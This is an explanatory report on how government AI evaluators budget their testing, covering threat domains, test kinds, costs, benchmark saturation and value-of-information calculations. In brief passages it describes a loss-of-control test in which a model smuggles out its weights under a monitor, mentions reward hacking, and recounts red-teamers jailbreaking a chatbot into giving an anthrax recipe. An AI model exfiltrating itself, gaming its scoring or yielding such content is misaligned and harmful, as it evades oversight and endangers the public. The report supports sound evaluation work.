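# How a government evaluator should divide a limited AI testing budget

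## Who tests AI models for governments, and what do they have to spend?

A public evaluator is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run their own safety tests before release. Since late 2023, several governments have also set up teams to check for themselves whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether people can keep it under control. Rishi Sunak, who created the British team as prime minister, explained in an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

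These teams are small. A single model may be dangerous in several unrelated ways, new models keep arriving, and the most informative tests are slow and need specialists who are hard to hire. No public evaluator can run every test on every model, so each has to choose which threats to examine, on which models and how closely. To choose well, evaluators need to know what each test costs and what it can reveal.

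### The evaluators

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026), it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In July 2026, a minister said that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. AISI has no regulatory power and tests models by agreement with their developers. According to The New York Times, the developers do not tell AISI how they trained the models.

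The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as an AI safety institute. The Commerce Secretary refocused it on national security and foreign competition in June 2025, and documents from then until autumn 2026 call it CAISI. Developers work with it voluntarily too. An Associated Press report of November 2026, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a center with no permanent leader, which had stopped publishing its research and whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

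The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both regulates and tests AI models. It enforces the sections of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, and the Act lets it demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission still negotiates access, and on June 1, 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

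Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore and China have formed similar institutes, and Australia's opened only in 2026. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than even CAISSI receives.

### What they test for

A threat domain is a class of harm, such as cyberattack. A threat model is narrower: a specific account of who causes the harm, by what steps, and where the AI helps. Evaluators usually organise their teams by domain and design individual tests around threat models. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six domains, which in plainer words are these:

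- Cyberattack. A criminal group has a model find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the program that exploits it.
- Chemical and biological weapons, which AISI files under "dual-use science". A model coaches someone with little laboratory training through the steps of making a pathogen.
- Loss of control, or "autonomous systems". A model that is doing legitimate work secretly copies its own weights, the numbers that make it up, to a server outside.
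- Other crime. A user asks how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, which is close to a question in AISI's own test set.
- Human influence. A chatbot shifts its users' political opinions, something AISI showed in a study in 2025 that chatbots can do.
- Societal resilience, meaning harms that appear only as AI spreads through the economy. Many banks come to depend on one model, say, and it fails them all on the same day.

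The first three get most of the attention because they could kill many people or damage a whole country. AISI uses similar criteria to choose a domain: the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, the most advanced models make it worse, and government is well placed to work on the remedy.

CAISSI works from a shorter list. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes one team for cyber, one for chemistry and biology, one for the security of AI agents (models that act through software tools), and one that follows the general capabilities of American and foreign models. No team is dedicated to loss of control, although the agent security team does look at "reward hacking", in which a model games its scoring instead of doing its task. Ministers and legislators therefore decide part of how effort is divided among threats before evaluators allocate their budgets.

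### Four kinds of test

A screening suite is a set of automated, quickly scored questions or short tasks that an evaluator runs on many models. AISI has more than 80 such evaluations for cyber skills, ranging in difficulty up to roughly the level of a professional. For its crime suite, staff and government partners wrote requests for criminal help, reworded them many times, gave them to a range of models and had a second model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Suites like these are easy to run before a release, but AISI thinks that in cyber they often fail to show the most a model can do.

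In an agentic test, the model uses tools to work through a long task, taking many steps on its own. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. To test for loss of control, AISI has built 50 tasks covering the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a set of weights while finishing a legitimate job, and another model monitors it for signs of theft.

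Red-teaming means skilled people, often with automated help, trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A New York Times reporter watched four of AISI's staff ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. CAISI has automated part of this work. Slides from March (NIST, 2026) describe a system that evolves its attacks over many rounds and measures how much effort each model takes to break.

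AISI also has experts test a model's abilities, as distinct from its safeguards. In what it calls expert probing, cyber and AI specialists jointly use a model to see how far a sophisticated attacker could get with it and how little human help the model needs.

An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without an AI model. AISI plans to give hacking tasks to people with modest skills, some with a model and others with only the internet, and see who gets further. Screening suites and agentic tests measure the model alone, so an uplift study comes closer to measuring the threat when a government fears an amateur with a weapon.

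### Money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The New York Times' figure of £360 million is more than five times as large, so it must cover several years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI but did not specify the number of years. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget to a little over £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate AISI's existing £66 million is worth about $89 million.

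CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year. The Associated Press called this about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, though it is closer to one-ninth of $89 million. In a June 2026 budget briefing, NIST (2026) put CAISSI's current funding at $11.0 million and asked Congress for $28.0 million for the fiscal year that began in October. The request emphasizes cyber threats, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and overall AI progress. With the full amount, CAISSI would have a little under a third of what AISI had before its October increase. Neither chamber had finished with the request at the time of the briefing, and the Associated Press was still reporting $10 million in November.

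The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million. That figure is the $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI could draw on the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which are now over, so $10 million is the safer number to plan with.

These sums all pay for more than testing. AISI's £66 million also funds research into making models safer, grants to outside scientists and a policy staff. CAISI also writes voluntary standards and takes part in international standards work.

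### What a full-sized evaluator might cost

IFP has also estimated CAISI's budget needs by working out how many people each task assigned to the center in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan would take, and what that would cost. A "limited" version of the center, able to run core evaluations on new American and foreign models and little else, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" version, able to carry out all the tasks the plan gives it, would cost $84 million a year.

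The calculation starts with the price of one technical employee. IFP takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and the rest of what NIST spends to keep someone at work. The result is about $350,000. In the equipped version these people work in four streams:

- bringing AI expertise into government, $3.5 million;
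- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million;
- monitoring the field and running the evaluations, $13.7 million;
- distributing findings, shaping international standards and dealing with industry, $10.2 million.

That makes $52.0 million. IFP then adds one leader or support employee for every six to ten technical employees, and a 10% buffer on salaries for other overheads. Contracts and grants add 10% of the combined payroll and buffer, and compute adds another 8%. The total is therefore about 1.3 times payroll (1.10 × 1.18).

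Those ratios can also be used to make a rough estimate of headcount from a budget, which is useful for CAISSI because the Associated Press and NIST report its funding but not its staff numbers. The employees in this table include support staff, for whom IFP assumes the same $350,000 cost.

| Annual budget | What the figure is | Employees | Contracts and grants | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
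| $10M | CAISSI's allocation | 22 | $0.8M | $0.7M |
| $15M | The same with half the loan | 33 | $1.3M | $1.0M |
| $26M | IFP, limited version | 57 | $2.2M | $1.8M |
| $28M | NIST request for 2027 | 62 | $2.4M | $1.9M |
| $84M | IFP, equipped version | 185 | $7.1M | $5.7M |

This estimate comes from an advocate. IFP wants Congress to enlarge CAISI, and it presents $84 million as a bargain, about the price of one F-35 fighter. Still, some of its assumptions lower the total. IFP assumes that other agencies will supply much of the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that industry will keep doing most of the general capability testing. It also assumes that an evaluation suite can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers who built it can move on to running it. That last assumption looks optimistic to me because models improve so fast. Once models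 score near the top of a test, it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule out danger (this is called saturation), and somebody has to build a harder one.

IFP acknowledges that its flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. AISI provides a rough check on IFP's ratios, under which $89 million would employ nearly 200 people. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams whose size it does not give. Its grants probably account for part of any gap between its headcount and that estimate. The ratios are most useful for planning small budgets. After paying its staff, a $10 million evaluator would have about $1.5 million left for all outside expertise and computing.

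### Staff, compute and time

Even with money, a government evaluator can struggle to hire experts. AISI pays at most £145,000 (about $195,000) to anyone below its senior leaders, and many of its people turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. At the end of September 2026, all six CAISSI teams were listed as not hiring, and the center requires US citizenship and work in person. Specialists also cannot easily replace one another. A good hacker, for example, cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

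A list of tests also leaves out much of what experts do. A model's score depends heavily on the tools and prompts used with it, so experts have to experiment with these until the model shows its full ability, a process called elicitation. IFP points out that evaluators then have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

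Compute, the processing power a test uses, matters most for agentic tests, in which a model may work for hours and an evaluator may want many attempts. IFP's 8% is a ratio to payroll and isn't based on a count of planned tests, so it is a poor guide to whether $0.7 million would be enough. AISI is unusually well supplied, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities that it doesn't have to pay for out of its £66 million. It can use them to run any model whose weights it holds. A closed model normally runs on its developer's own servers, so the evaluator depends on the developer for compute as well as permission.

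The scarcest resource may be time with a model before release. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

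The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Some press accounts, including PPC Land's, describe the window as the 30 days before public release, which may come later. The order does not specify whether evaluators keep their access between the two releases. It does not require anyone to take part, and it expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

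The order also ties the window to one threat domain. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. As worded, the order would exclude a model with alarming capabilities in biology but ordinary ones in hacking. CAISSI can still reach such a model through its own agreements with developers, which NIST describes as giving it privileged access before and after release and permission to try to break the safeguards. It is hard to know how the framework works in practice because the White House finalised it in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, outsiders still could not tell which models it covers, among other things, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

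Thirty days is about 22 working days. If CAISSI had 22 employees and all of them spent that time testing a single model, they could do about 480 person-days of work, or a little over two years of work for one person. In practice, several would be managers or standards writers, and a second developer might bring another model in the same month. A screening suite fits easily into 30 days, as does a red-team attack that succeeds in six hours. An uplift study is much harder to fit in because it requires recruiting participants first.

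AISI has worked faster than that when it had to. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But when access depends on a developer's goodwill, the developer can refuse it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounted that the prime minister had to answer questions about it in the House of Commons.

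## What does each kind of test cost?

An evaluator pays once to build a test, and again each time it runs the test on another model. Building a test means writing the tasks, checking the answers and often paying experts to attempt the tasks to get a human score for comparison. Running it means buying compute and having staff connect the model, restart whatever breaks and read the results. Published prices suggest that the roughly $1.5 million CAISSI (formerly CAISI) has left after paying its staff would buy a great many runs of existing tests, but few new tests.

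The highest published costs for building a test are in biology. A trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work with and without AI, cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote about it for METR, an organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own. He compared it with two well-known benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, so a set of questions can cost more than a laboratory trial.

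Running a finished test is far cheaper than building one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, even though each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

The table below gives these prices and some others. An "attempt" is one try at one task, and a "full run" takes one model through every task in the test. Most of the running costs come from two collections, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

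| Kind of test | Example | Cost | What it pays for | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening suite | Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4M (estimate) | Building | 2025 | METR |
| Screening suite | LAB-Bench | $2.9M | Building | 2024 | METR |
| Screening suite | HELM, 42 kinds of language task | $85 to $10,926 | Full run on a paid model | 2022 | Hugging Face |
| Agentic test | TAU-bench Airline, 50 customer-service tasks | Median $22, maximum $180 | Full run | March 2026 | Ndzomga |
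| Agentic test | SWE-bench Verified, 50 software repairs | Median $163, maximum $1,600 | Full run | March 2026 | Ndzomga |
| Agentic test | GAIA, 165 research questions | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Full run | March 2026 | Ndzomga |
| Agentic test | AISI's hacking tasks | Average about $10, maximum under $60 | One attempt | Models up to November 2025 | AISI |
| Agentic test | RE-Bench, 7 AI research tasks | $140 to $840 | Full run, chip time only | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
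| Agentic test | PaperBench, replicating 20 AI papers | About $9,500 | Full run and grading | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Uplift study | Active Site trial | $1.9M | Whole study | 2025 | METR |

Red-teaming is harder to price this way. Its main cost is specialists' hours, so the bill depends on how long they keep trying.

### Why the same tasks can cost 33 times as much

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton, runs many models through the same agentic tests and records what each one costs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. That averages $1.84 an attempt, but some runs cost far more. The $2,829 run of GAIA on HAL's leaderboard cost about $17 a question. The team also left one model out of a web-browsing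 benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

None of HAL's nine benchmarks tests a dangerous capability. Kapoor and colleagues put off adding a cybersecurity benchmark because it was hard to integrate. HAL is a guide to what agentic tests cost, but a public evaluator would still need other tests for the threats it evaluates.

Costs vary widely even when the tasks stay the same. According to Hugging Face, the Exgentic project spent $22,000 comparing agents on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost. Hugging Face attributes much of that spread to the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, controls its input at each step and determines when it stops.

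Scaffolds affect the bill because they usually send the model the whole record of its work so far at each step, and the developer charges for reading it again. If every step adds the same amount of text, a 50-step run is billed for about four times as much reading as a 25-step run. Many developers charge less for repeated text, a discount known as caching, and the $2,829 for GAIA is the price before any such discount.

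Token prices also affect the cost of a test. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, at least 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 and $0.40. A test can cost more, too, if the evaluator gives the model a larger token budget.

On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, for nearly the same accuracy. They attribute the difference to the scaffold, but the cheaper run used GPT-5 and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the ninefold gap probably comes from the models.

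Spending more on a test does not reliably produce a better measurement. One GAIA run cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the questions right, while another agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. An evaluator that wants to measure a model's full ability therefore has to try several set-ups on a small sample first, which takes staff time.

### Repeating tests and cutting them down

Most of these prices cover only one attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. On one customer-service benchmark, a success rate of 60% on a single try fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Hugging Face calculates that running all of HAL's attempts eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

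Evaluators can reduce the cost by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail are little help in judging which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the ranking of agents almost unchanged.

But whether a model can do something dangerous usually matters more to a public evaluator than how it ranks. Ndzomga found that small subsets of tasks were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score than its rank, especially with an unfamiliar scaffold. The filter also removes the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would first appear. I would use the filter to track general progress but keep the hard tasks in any test meant to rule out a threat.

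### Staff time

Even CAISSI seems unlikely to run out of money before it runs into technical limits on the benchmarks priced here, although Hugging Face argues that AI safety institutes now do. The highest prices for the seven HAL benchmarks in Ndzomga's table add up to about $7,600, and no single model reached the highest price on all seven. Eight repeats would bring the total to $61,000 per model. IFP's ratios would give CAISSI $0.7 million for compute, enough to test about 11 models a year at that price. Newer models may cost more, and much longer tasks certainly would.

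Staff time is a tighter constraint. Before HAL built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee per year, that week costs about $6,700, roughly 40 times the median price of a full run of SWE-bench Verified. HAL's software cut the set-up to hours, but writing it took substantial engineering work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work in more detail. Staff connect the new model, choose a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, and launch about 1,000 attempts, six for each task. These should finish in a day, but in practice the software breaks or a task needs fixing, and several people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

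At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000 in compute. Three employees working on the tests for two weeks would cost about $40,000. METR does not give its staffing, so three is only an illustration, but even one employee working for two weeks would cost more than the compute.

Building a test takes even more skilled time. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $100,000 at IFP's rate, not counting the work of designing the tasks. A full run of the finished test costs less than $1,000 in chip time.

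The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, including time to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. Four people would be nearly a fifth of CAISSI's estimated staff and would cost $1.4 million at IFP's rate, so the $1.9 million was either spent mostly on salaries or doesn't include all of them. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can organise such a study is a bigger obstacle than the money, and expects later trials to go faster now that a team has learned how to run one.

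### Cost per model tested

To compare a test that is expensive to build with one that is expensive to run, an evaluator can spread the building cost over the models it will test:

Cost per model = B ÷ N + R

Here B is the cost of building the test, and R is the cost of running it on one more model. Both should include staff time. N is the number of models the evaluator tests while the test stays useful, which is the number tested per year times the test's useful life in years.

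Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models a year, which is roughly AISI's pace, and each costs $10,000 to run: a person-week of work and about $3,000 of compute. A benchmark that saturates in six months covers 6 models, and one that lasts three years covers 36. These are the results for benchmarks as expensive as the two in biology:

| Building cost | Cost per model if useful for six months | Cost per model if useful for three years |
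| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.4M | $77,000 | $21,000 |
| $2.9M | $493,000 | $91,000 |

In all four cases, building accounts for more than half of the cost, though only barely for the $0.4 million benchmark that lasts three years. For these tests, the benchmark's lifetime and the number of models tested matter equally, and both matter much more than the compute bill. An evaluator that tested only four models a year would test two with the six-month benchmark, and the cheaper version would cost it $210,000 per model. Small evaluators therefore have the most to gain from borrowing a test. For a public benchmark, B may be little more than the cost of the person-week needed to set it up.

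Building costs will probably make up a larger share of the total as old capabilities get cheaper to run. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of the $2,829 GAIA run would cost about $220 a year later. Testing the newest models does not get cheaper in the same way, because they often do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that testing them thoroughly and on time may cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier argues that this is worth paying because the same capabilities soon become cheap enough for many more people to use, so an evaluator that waits for the lower price has less time to warn anyone.

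The formula also applies to Righetti's comparison of benchmarks and trials. Replacing a $2.9 million benchmark every six months would cost $5.8 million a year, while the two trials a year that Righetti suggests would cost $3.8 million. Replacing the $0.4 million benchmark as often would cost $0.8 million a year. So a trial can be cheaper than a benchmark, but only if the benchmark is expensive and short-lived. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models in the same trial lowers the cost per model.

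### How long does a test stay useful?

Sources disagree about how long a test suite lasts. The six-month case is close to Righetti's claim that models beat most benchmarks within months, and the three-year case is close to IFP's staffing plan, which is based on a suite lasting many years.

The broadest evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one, it compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap. It classed a benchmark as highly saturated if the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, meaning the test could no longer reliably distinguish between the top models. By that measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old.

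Nearly half of the oldest benchmarks could still separate the best models, but this supports IFP less than it might seem, because benchmarks that everyone had solved and abandoned were less likely to be in the sample. Akhtar and colleagues needed benchmarks with current leaderboards, and took many of them from tests that developers kept reporting. The percentages are also sensitive to how uncertainty was calculated. When the researchers changed how strongly it depended on the size of the test, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

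More importantly, telling the top models apart is different from ruling out danger. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, the year the test came out. Later models might still get different scores on it, but an evaluator can't use it to clear any model that beats the experts. Conversely, if the five best models all scored close to zero on a test of bomb-making, Akhtar and colleagues' index could class the test as saturated, but a public evaluator could still use it to rule out that danger.

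METR's own tasks are closer to what a public evaluator would run, but they quickly became less useful. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Experts had built the original tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty, but the set was useful at the top of that range for only about a year, and the enlargement added just a few months.

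Keeping a test's questions secret may not do much to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the answers, but a model that has really become better at virology will still pass. Larger tests cost more to build, but they saturated less. Tests put together by experts also cost more and seemed to last longer, although differences in the tests' ages make that finding uncertain.

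IFP's assumption is more plausible for other parts of an evaluator's work. Software for running tests can outlast any one set of tasks. Tests for political propaganda or hidden backdoors in foreign models measure how a model behaves, so they don't automatically become obsolete as models grow more capable. Even a saturated ability test can still show that a weak model lacks the ability being tested. But the evidence favours Righetti on tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities in the newest models, and I would budget for those tests to stay useful for six to twelve months.

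## How can one tell whether a test is worth its cost?

A test is worth paying for when its result could lead somebody to make a better decision. If a government would delay a model's release whatever the test found, the test would not improve that decision. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a result before deciding.

The method began with Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on statistical decisions at Harvard in 1961, according to *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, an article about protecting the Great Barrier Reef. In 1966 Ronald Howard published a paper on what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' bids in advance. He argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities.

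The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* present it as a basic theorem that if evidence is free and might change a decision, waiting for it is strictly better than deciding now. But tests cost money and take time, so an evaluator also needs to know how much a test would improve the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has to advise on the release of a new model that might help with one kind of attack. The evaluator estimates the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.1. If the model is dangerous and nobody acts, the harm will cost $1,000 million. Precautions, such as delaying the release while the developer strengthens the safeguards, would cost $50 million and prevent the harm completely. These numbers are illustrative.

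Without a test, inaction costs $100 million on average (0.1 × $1,000 million) and precautions cost $50 million, so the evaluator should recommend precautions. Precautions have the lower average cost whenever the chance of danger is above 0.05, because 0.05 × $1,000 million is $50 million.

A perfect test would let the evaluator take precautions only with dangerous models. The average cost would then be $5 million (0.1 × $50 million), which is $45 million less than without a test. That saving is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no test for this threat can be worth more. Because the evaluator would take precautions even without a test, the perfect test prevents no additional harm, and the whole saving comes from not delaying safe models.

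In general:

EVPI = min_a E[C(a, θ)] − E[min_a C(a, θ)]

Here a is the action, θ is the truth about the model, and C is the cost of taking action a when θ is the truth. E means the average over the possible values of θ, and min_a means choosing the action with the lowest cost. The evaluator chooses before it knows θ in the first term and afterwards in the second.

A real test gives a result x, which changes the probabilities without settling the matter. Its worth is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

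EVSI = min_a E[C(a, θ)] − E_x[min_a E[C(a, θ) | x]]

The second term is now the average cost when the evaluator sees x, updates its probabilities and then picks the best action.

A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 90 of the dangerous models and 180 of the safe ones, so one in three flagged models would be dangerous, and precautions are clearly worthwhile for them. It would clear 10 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, and the evaluator can skip the precautions. Precautions for the 270 flagged models cost $13,500 million, and missing 10 dangerous models costs $10,000 million. That averages $23.5 million per model, compared with $50 million if the evaluator took precautions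 with every model, so the test is worth $26.5 million per model.

If the sensitivity is only 0.6, the test clears 40 dangerous models along with the 720 safe ones. A cleared model then has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, which is still above 5%, so the evaluator takes precautions whatever the result.

| Test | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Best action | Value |
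| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.8 | 25% | 5.3% | Precautions either way | $0 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8 | 33% | 1.4% | Precautions only if flagged | $26.5M |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | Precautions only if flagged | $45M |

The weaker test moves the evaluator's estimate from 10% to either 25% or 5.3%, but neither result changes the best action. With this specificity, the test has value only if its sensitivity exceeds about 0.62.

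The value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that this value is only an upper limit on what someone gains if they use the result badly. A minister who trusted every clearance from the weaker test would skip precautions for the 40 dangerous models it missed. The average cost would be $52 million per model, $2 million more than with no test.

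The most expensive benchmark in the previous section's calculation cost $493,000 per model tested, and the better test here is worth more than 50 times that. When the stakes of a decision are this high, almost any test that could change it is worth the money, and the harder problem is choosing between tests.

### How much evidence a clean result needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from the costs of the two possible errors and works out how strong a reassuring result must be. The rule is:

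τ = 1 ÷ (L × O)

L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. A clean result justifies release only if it is at most τ times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

In the worked example, missing a danger costs $950 million more than precautions would have, and unnecessary precautions waste $50 million, so L is 950/50, or 19. The odds of danger are 1 to 9, so τ is 9/19, or about 0.47. The better test clears 10% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, a ratio of 0.125, which is well below τ. The weaker test's ratio of 0.5 is slightly too high.

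Kaur applies the rule to benchmarks in which a model answers many prompts and gives no harmful answer. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate with one that does so half as often. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and initially considers the two kinds of model equally likely. It needs 915 harmless answers if the unacceptable rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

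Those numbers are right only if every prompt is an independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much evidence as 29% of that number of independent prompts. The evaluator would then need about 3,100 prompts instead of 915. Adding more variations on the same questions therefore costs money without adding much evidence.

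### Choosing between tests

An evaluator with limited staff can't run every test that is worth more than its cost, so it should fund the test that adds the most value per unit of its scarcest resource. That resource is usually skilled staff time, though before a release it may be days of access to the model.

A test's value depends on which tests the evaluator has already used, because tests overlap. Suppose the evaluator in the example has already used the better test and is considering a second one that is just as accurate and makes independent errors. On its own, the second test would also be worth $26.5 million, but after the first it adds only $1.35 million. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous ones that the first test missed, but it would also flag 144 safe models that the first test had cleared. Averaged over all 1,000 models, the harm averted is worth $9 million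 per model and the additional precautions cost $7.65 million. If both tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, the second adds even less.

Tests that answer different questions can also overlap in value. *Value of Information Analysis*, published by the professional health economics society ISPOR, describes the expected value of perfect parameter information, which is the value of settling one uncertainty while leaving the others open. Suppose the model is dangerous only if it is capable enough (a 20% chance) and its safeguards are weak (an independent 50% chance). The overall chance is still 10%. Learning whether the model is capable would be worth $40 million, and learning whether the safeguards are weak, $25 million. Learning both would be worth $45 million, so an evaluator that has settled the first question gains only $5 million by settling the second.

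The next table adds staff times, which are also illustrative, and a second threat with the same costs but a 20% chance of danger.

| Test | Threat | Sensitivity and specificity | Staff time | Value on its own | Value per person-week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated suite | First | 0.9 and 0.8 | 4 person-weeks | $26.5M | $6.6M |
| Expert study | First | 0.95 and 0.95 | 20 person-weeks | $38M | $1.9M |
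| Automated suite | Second | 0.9 and 0.8 | 4 person-weeks | $13M | $3.3M |

With eight person-weeks, the evaluator should run both automated suites, which together are worth $39.5 million. The expert study would then add $11.5 million in value, or about $0.6 million per person-week. Ranking tests by their standalone value would put the study first and leave the second threat unexamined until much later.

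Picking one test at a time can go wrong when a single test would take up much of the budget, so evaluators should compare whole combinations in that case. An evaluator with 24 person-weeks that picked the two suites first would have 16 left, too few for the study. The study and the second threat's suite would fit exactly and together be worth $51 million. The first threat's suite adds nothing to that pair, because none of its results would change a decision based on the study.

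### When nobody acts on the result

An accurate test has no decision value if decision-makers ignore it. This may have happened in the United States in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on July 1, according to Conner.

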